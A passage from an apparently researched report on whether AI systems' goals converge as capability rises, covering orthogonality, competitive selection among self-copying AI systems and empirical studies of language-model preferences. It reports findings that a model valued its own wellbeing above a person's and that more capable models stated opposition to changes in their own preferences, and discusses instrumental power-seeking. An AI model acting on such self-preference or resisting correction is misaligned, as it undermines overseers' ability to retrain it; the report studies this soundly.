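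If there are no moral truths, they see even less reason to expect agreement, because reflection leaves too many choices open. Even two people who both decided to maximize pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. The argument is strongest when people want exactly the best outcome by their own standards. People who would accept a merely good outcome could agree on much more.

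AI systems with different final goals might seem to agree in the same way, because they pursue the same instrumental goals, such as power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that agents would converge on power, but warns that it may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its final goals. The idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Two such agents might behave very similarly while gaining power and then use it for entirely different ends.

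### Competition can also make goals alike

Agents can become alike without any of them reflecting on their goals. Assadi gives the example of farming. Farmers could get more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers could, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Nearly everyone ended up living in farming societies, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the hunter-gatherers they replaced. Nobody chose this outcome for humanity, and Assadi thinks most people would have rejected it.

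Something similar could happen to AI systems that can copy and modify themselves. Suppose two kinds of system start in equal numbers. One uses all its resources to make copies and grows by 10 percent per generation. The other spends a little on things it values for their own sake and grows by 9 percent. After 500 generations, about 99 percent of all systems only make copies. Goals have converged on whatever spreads fastest, which may not be good or something anyone would endorse.

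The traits that competition favours depend on who or what does the selecting. Heylighen argues that people keep the AI systems they find useful, so selection makes these systems submissive and inclined to flatter rather than ruthless. This holds while users do the choosing, but it would no longer hold for systems that could obtain resources and copy themselves without human customers.

Assadi describes three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. If each has a 50 percent chance of being absent, given that the earlier ones are absent, the chance that all three are absent is one in eight. If all three are absent, Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future.

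The World Values Survey covers an unusual period for testing whether competition selects among societies' practices and institutions. Many countries are rich enough to keep practices that put them at a disadvantage, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate the institutions that suit it less well. Forty years of surveys could therefore show little sign of this selection even if it proved decisive in the long run.

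### What each pattern would imply

Lasting differences in values among human societies would be stronger evidence about AI agents than convergence would. Societies share a biology and a long history of contact, so if their values still differ, agents with less in common have even less reason to converge. If societies do converge, their shared biology and contact could be the reason, so their convergence is weak evidence about AI. An exception is a group of AI systems that learned from nearly the same text, since they might have more in common than Sweden and Pakistan do.

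The table uses the strong reading of orthogonality from the start of the report, which is that knowing how capable an agent is doesn't help much in predicting its goals. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* describes an even stronger version, in which a highly intelligent agent is almost equally likely to have any set of motivations. That version is implausible regardless of the survey results, because developers choose some goals far more often than others.

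| Pattern among societies | What it suggests about the strong reading | How much weight it can bear for AI | What it implies for an AI system's initial goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | It is false for societies if values become more alike as capability rises | Little, unless societies without contact converged through reasoning alone | Mistakes might correct themselves, but only in systems that share the cause of the convergence |
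| Persistent divergence | It gains support if equally capable societies stay apart, but not if some societies simply remain poor | Some, as a warning against expecting very different agents to converge | Developers should not count on greater capability to bring different goals together |
| Weak path dependence | It is partly wrong, because capability moves values in a predictable direction, but differences from the past remain | Little for the shared direction, which may depend on human needs, and somewhat more for the lasting differences | Goals might shift as capability grows, but differences in the initial goals would remain |
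| Strong path dependence | It gains support, because capability predicts little unless the starting point is also known | Some, though the historical evidence for the strong form is itself uncertain | The choice matters most here, because small early mistakes could lead to very different final goals |

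## Whether more capable AI models share preferences

Researchers can also compare AI models with one another, without inferring anything from human societies. Several recent studies report that language models "converge", but the word means different things in different studies. Models may give similar answers, such as naming the same tree when asked to name one. They may state similar preferences, picking the same option when a researcher describes two possible outcomes. Or they may share final goals, working toward the same things when they act.

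Step 4 of the argument from history is about final goals. Models, like people answering a survey, can have different reasons for agreeing in the other two ways.

### Similar answers

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 language models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and asked for one-word replies. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees named. When the prompt allowed any word, 46 percent of the replies were "serendipity".

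People's answers vary much more than the models' answers. In 20 categories for which psychologists had recorded people's first answers, the most common answer made up an average of 69 percent of the models' replies and 36 percent of the people's. The comparison is rough, because the people were American undergraduates listing as many examples as they could.

Answers did not clearly become more uniform as developers released newer models. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time, but some recent Claude models became less so. Across the six main developers, Parikh found no significant trend after separating small models from large ones. Release order is only a rough proxy for capability, but these results give little support to the idea that models' answers become more alike as the models become more capable.

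Much of the uniformity seems to begin in pre-training, when a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Developers then train the resulting base model to follow instructions. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied how often a single model repeats itself, not how similar two models are. They taught a base model to write metaphors, using 34 examples on other subjects and one that compared time to a sandwich. When they asked for metaphors about time, 48 percent of the replies still compared it to a river. The model picked up an implausible comparison only after seeing it about five to seven times.

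Parikh found a similar pattern across models. When ranking a short list of the panel's most common answers, base models already put the most popular one first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. The first stage of instruction training raised how often one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, gave the panel's favourite answer from 23 to 54 percent. Word frequency alone does not explain the favourites, since "potato" is a more common word than "carrot" but carrot made up 92 percent of the vegetable answers.

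Later training can also make models differ. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same base model, yet V3.2's answers were typically a third as likely as V3-0324's to match those of other models. Much of this gap arose because V3.2's answers varied more.

### How researchers measure stated preferences

The main evidence that more capable models have similar preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, and in both orders because some models pick "A" whatever it stands for. A model that does this chooses each outcome half the time, which the researchers counted as indifference.

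From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more strongly the model favours it. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent choices. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. A computer searches for the utilities that best fit the model's choices. The better they predict choices left out of the fitting, the more coherent the preferences are.

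Each model now has a list of utilities, one for each outcome. To compare two lists *u* and *v*, Mazeika and colleagues used cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (√Σ*u*ᵢ² × √Σ*v*ᵢ²).

This equals 1 if the two lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The measure of capability was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects. Models with higher MMLU scores had more similar utilities. A second test compared each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score. The spread of utilities within these groups also fell as scores rose.

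Mazeika and colleagues suspect that large models share preferences because they are pre-trained on much of the same text. If so, this is a case of Galton's problem: the models are not independent of each other, so their agreement is weak evidence of what capability does by itself.

Some of the shared preferences were ones that a moral realist would not expect a wiser agent to discover. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, but also more opposed to future changes in their own preferences. This opposition to change resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity, although the models only stated a preference and did not resist any actual change.

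### What could produce the rising similarity

Part of the trend may arise because weak models have hardly any stable preferences. Suppose that two models' true preferences have a correlation of 0.9. If half of the variation in each model's measured utilities is noise, the measured correlation will be only 0.45. If 5 percent is noise, it will be about 0.86. Models would then appear to converge as they became more consistent, even if their underlying preferences grew no more similar. Mazeika and colleagues found that less capable models were less decisive and less coherent. Measuring each model twice, with independent questions, would show how much of the trend is due to noise.

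Agreement about extreme outcomes can also hide disagreement about everything else. Suppose both models give an asteroid strike a utility of −10, but one gives a kayak 1 and a horse −1, and the other does the reverse. The cosine similarity of their utilities is 98/102, or about 0.96, even though they have opposite preferences about kayaks and horses. A model may need some capability to rank an asteroid strike as worse than losing a kayak, but agreement on that ranking is only a small part of a shared value system.

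The later studies mostly repeat the method with newer models. In *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) asked models from several developers to choose between pairs of people, companies and countries. Parikh describes the resulting rankings as nearly identical, which suggests that the similarity in stated preferences extends beyond the original 500 outcomes. But the models still share much of their training data, so the result does not show why they agree.

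### Whether preferences survive rewording

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the models' preferences changed when they translated the questions, altered the punctuation, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long software logs. The rankings stayed much the same. They report these checks for only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and none of the changes gave the models a different task.

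In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) did change the task, giving five models choices between 50 outcomes either as a plain question or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings remained very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average about 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

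The implied rates of exchange changed more. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but for none of them when writing a news article or Reddit post or answering a plain question. These results support a shared broad ordering of good and bad outcomes, but cast doubt on precise claims about how many lives a model would trade for something else. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the preferences themselves had changed or only the models' guesses about what users wanted.

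A different test strengthens one option and checks whether the model still chooses it. A model that would rather save ten people than receive a car should also prefer saving a hundred people to receiving the car. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from weakest to strongest, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. They counted a model's choices for an outcome as coherent only if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

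| GPT-5.4 version | Coherent sequences without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved coherence at every model size, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle-sized one. The test is strict, because a single small dip makes a whole sequence fail, but random dips would not obviously favour the middle-sized model.

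By contrast, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models had fewer circular preferences. It compared 20 models that ranged widely in capability, while the table covers three sizes from one family. The two studies also measured different things. A model can rank a fixed set of options consistently and still respond erratically when one of them improves.

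Two other papers give reason for caution about short questions. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that changing the wording of trolley problems, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several, moved models' answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that the values five small models expressed in short answers correlated only weakly with those in their longer responses.

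### Putting the World Values Survey to models

Some researchers ask models the same questions that people answer in surveys. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models' answers with survey data on ten dimensions and reports that advanced models converge on a concentrated, idealized "value core". It also finds that a model's answers vary widely when researchers repeat a question, so a single score describes its values poorly.

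The language of the prompt matters in some tests but not others. GPT-4o ranked the outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' test similarly in seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian. But Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu, Song and Zhang in which models' cultural tendencies varied with the language. Both results could be right, because speakers of every language prefer a cure to a catastrophe but may disagree about obedience or divorce.

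*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell showing that scores for how closely a model matches a culture are highly unstable across formats and phrasings. A model placed beside Sweden on the Inglehart–Welzel map might therefore move if the questions were reworded. Even if it stayed there, its position could come from the texts it learned from or the people who rated its answers, so it would not show that capability leads to Swedish values.

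*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) had models predict the answers of people in particular countries and survey waves, rather than give their own. The models represented differences between countries better than changes over time. This tests how accurately models represent human values, and a model could do that well without holding any of those values.

### Differences between developers' models

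If capability determined preferences, equally capable models from different developers should make similar choices. Wang and colleagues tested this with 20 models from ten developers. Each model chose between two questions or two work tasks and then had to start on the one it chose, so each choice had a small consequence.

The models largely agreed on which types of question they preferred. They favoured explaining concepts and avoided making ethical judgements, and the typical correlation between two models' rankings of question types was 0.79. For work tasks, grouped by industry, the correlations were only about 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models showed no agreement. Weaker models tended to share preferences with each other on these tasks, as did stronger models. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that weaker models had less in common with one another. Wang and colleagues suggest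 that weak and strong models may have been trained differently, or that some preferences appear only in more capable models.

The models behaved less alike when they had more freedom to act. Each one wrote 20 essays on subjects of its choice, and another model classified 84 percent as "contemplative". But when the models had free time with a web browser and a command line, Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These two models had the same score on the study's capability index, so capability does not explain the difference.

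AI models also differ in their attitudes to risk. According to Wang and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster's *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested avoided risk in economic choices, but to very different degrees.

Developers can also deliberately change a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens. They designed the training to preserve the model's other abilities, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 percent. A developer could presumably use the same method to move a model away from the assembly's views. Similar preferences among commercial models may therefore partly reflect developers aiming for similar products.

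### Whether stated preferences act as goals

An agent's final goal should affect what it does when its actions can help achieve that goal. Mazeika and colleagues found some sign of this in answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. But naming a painting is still a stated preference, and the models did not have to do anything to save it.

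Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a harder test. They first worked out how each of seven models ranked outcomes such as political policies and saving lives in different countries. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant proposals, incident reports or translations. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked that outcome highly in half of the prompts and low in the other half.

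If the rankings reflected goals, the models should have worked harder for the outcomes they favoured. A panel of AI judges, which did not know what the sponsor had offered, preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time. This is consistent with chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval (48.7 to 53.6) includes 50 percent.

The models could do better work when the prompt stressed the importance of doing well. The judges preferred that work 76.8 percent of the time over work done without the encouragement. The models did worse when success would fund something harmful, winning 40.5 percent of comparisons against entries with no sponsor. So consequences could affect the models' work, but the models' own rankings did not predict when this would happen.

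This is good evidence against treating every measured utility as a goal. It is weaker evidence that models have no goals. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and some of the low-ranked outcomes were still good, such as saving lives in another country. The response to harmful causes may be closer to a goal, but developers train their models to avoid helping with harm. If many models share that aversion, it is probably because their developers all wanted it.

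### How to separate capability from shared training

These studies mostly compare models that companies had built already, so the more capable models also tend to be newer and to have had more elaborate training. A better experiment would train new models at several levels of capability and independently vary their pre-training text and their later training. The text could come from different languages and periods, with as little overlap as possible. Separate teams would do the later training, using different methods and aiming for different behaviour.

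The researchers would then measure how similar pairs of equally capable models are, and whether that similarity rises with capability. The possible causes predict different results:

| Pair of models | If capability is the cause | If shared text is the cause | If shared later training is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different text, different later training | Similarity rises | No rise | No rise |
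| Same text, different later training | Similarity rises | Similarity rises | No rise |
| Different text, same later training | Similarity rises | No rise | Similarity rises |

The top row matters most for step 4, because only capability predicts a rise there. The experiment would also need to correct for noise, repeat the questions in several contexts and test whether models act on their preferences. Even then, all the models would have learned from text written by people, so the result might not extend to agents that didn't.

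Switching a model's reasoning on or off is an easier but partial test, since it usually changes the model's performance without changing what it learned. Parikh did this with 25 models, and 22 of them gave more conventional one-word answers when they reasoned. On average, their answers became about one and a half times as likely to match those of other models. This is some evidence that reasoning makes answers more alike, though the models may just have used it to work out which answer people expect.
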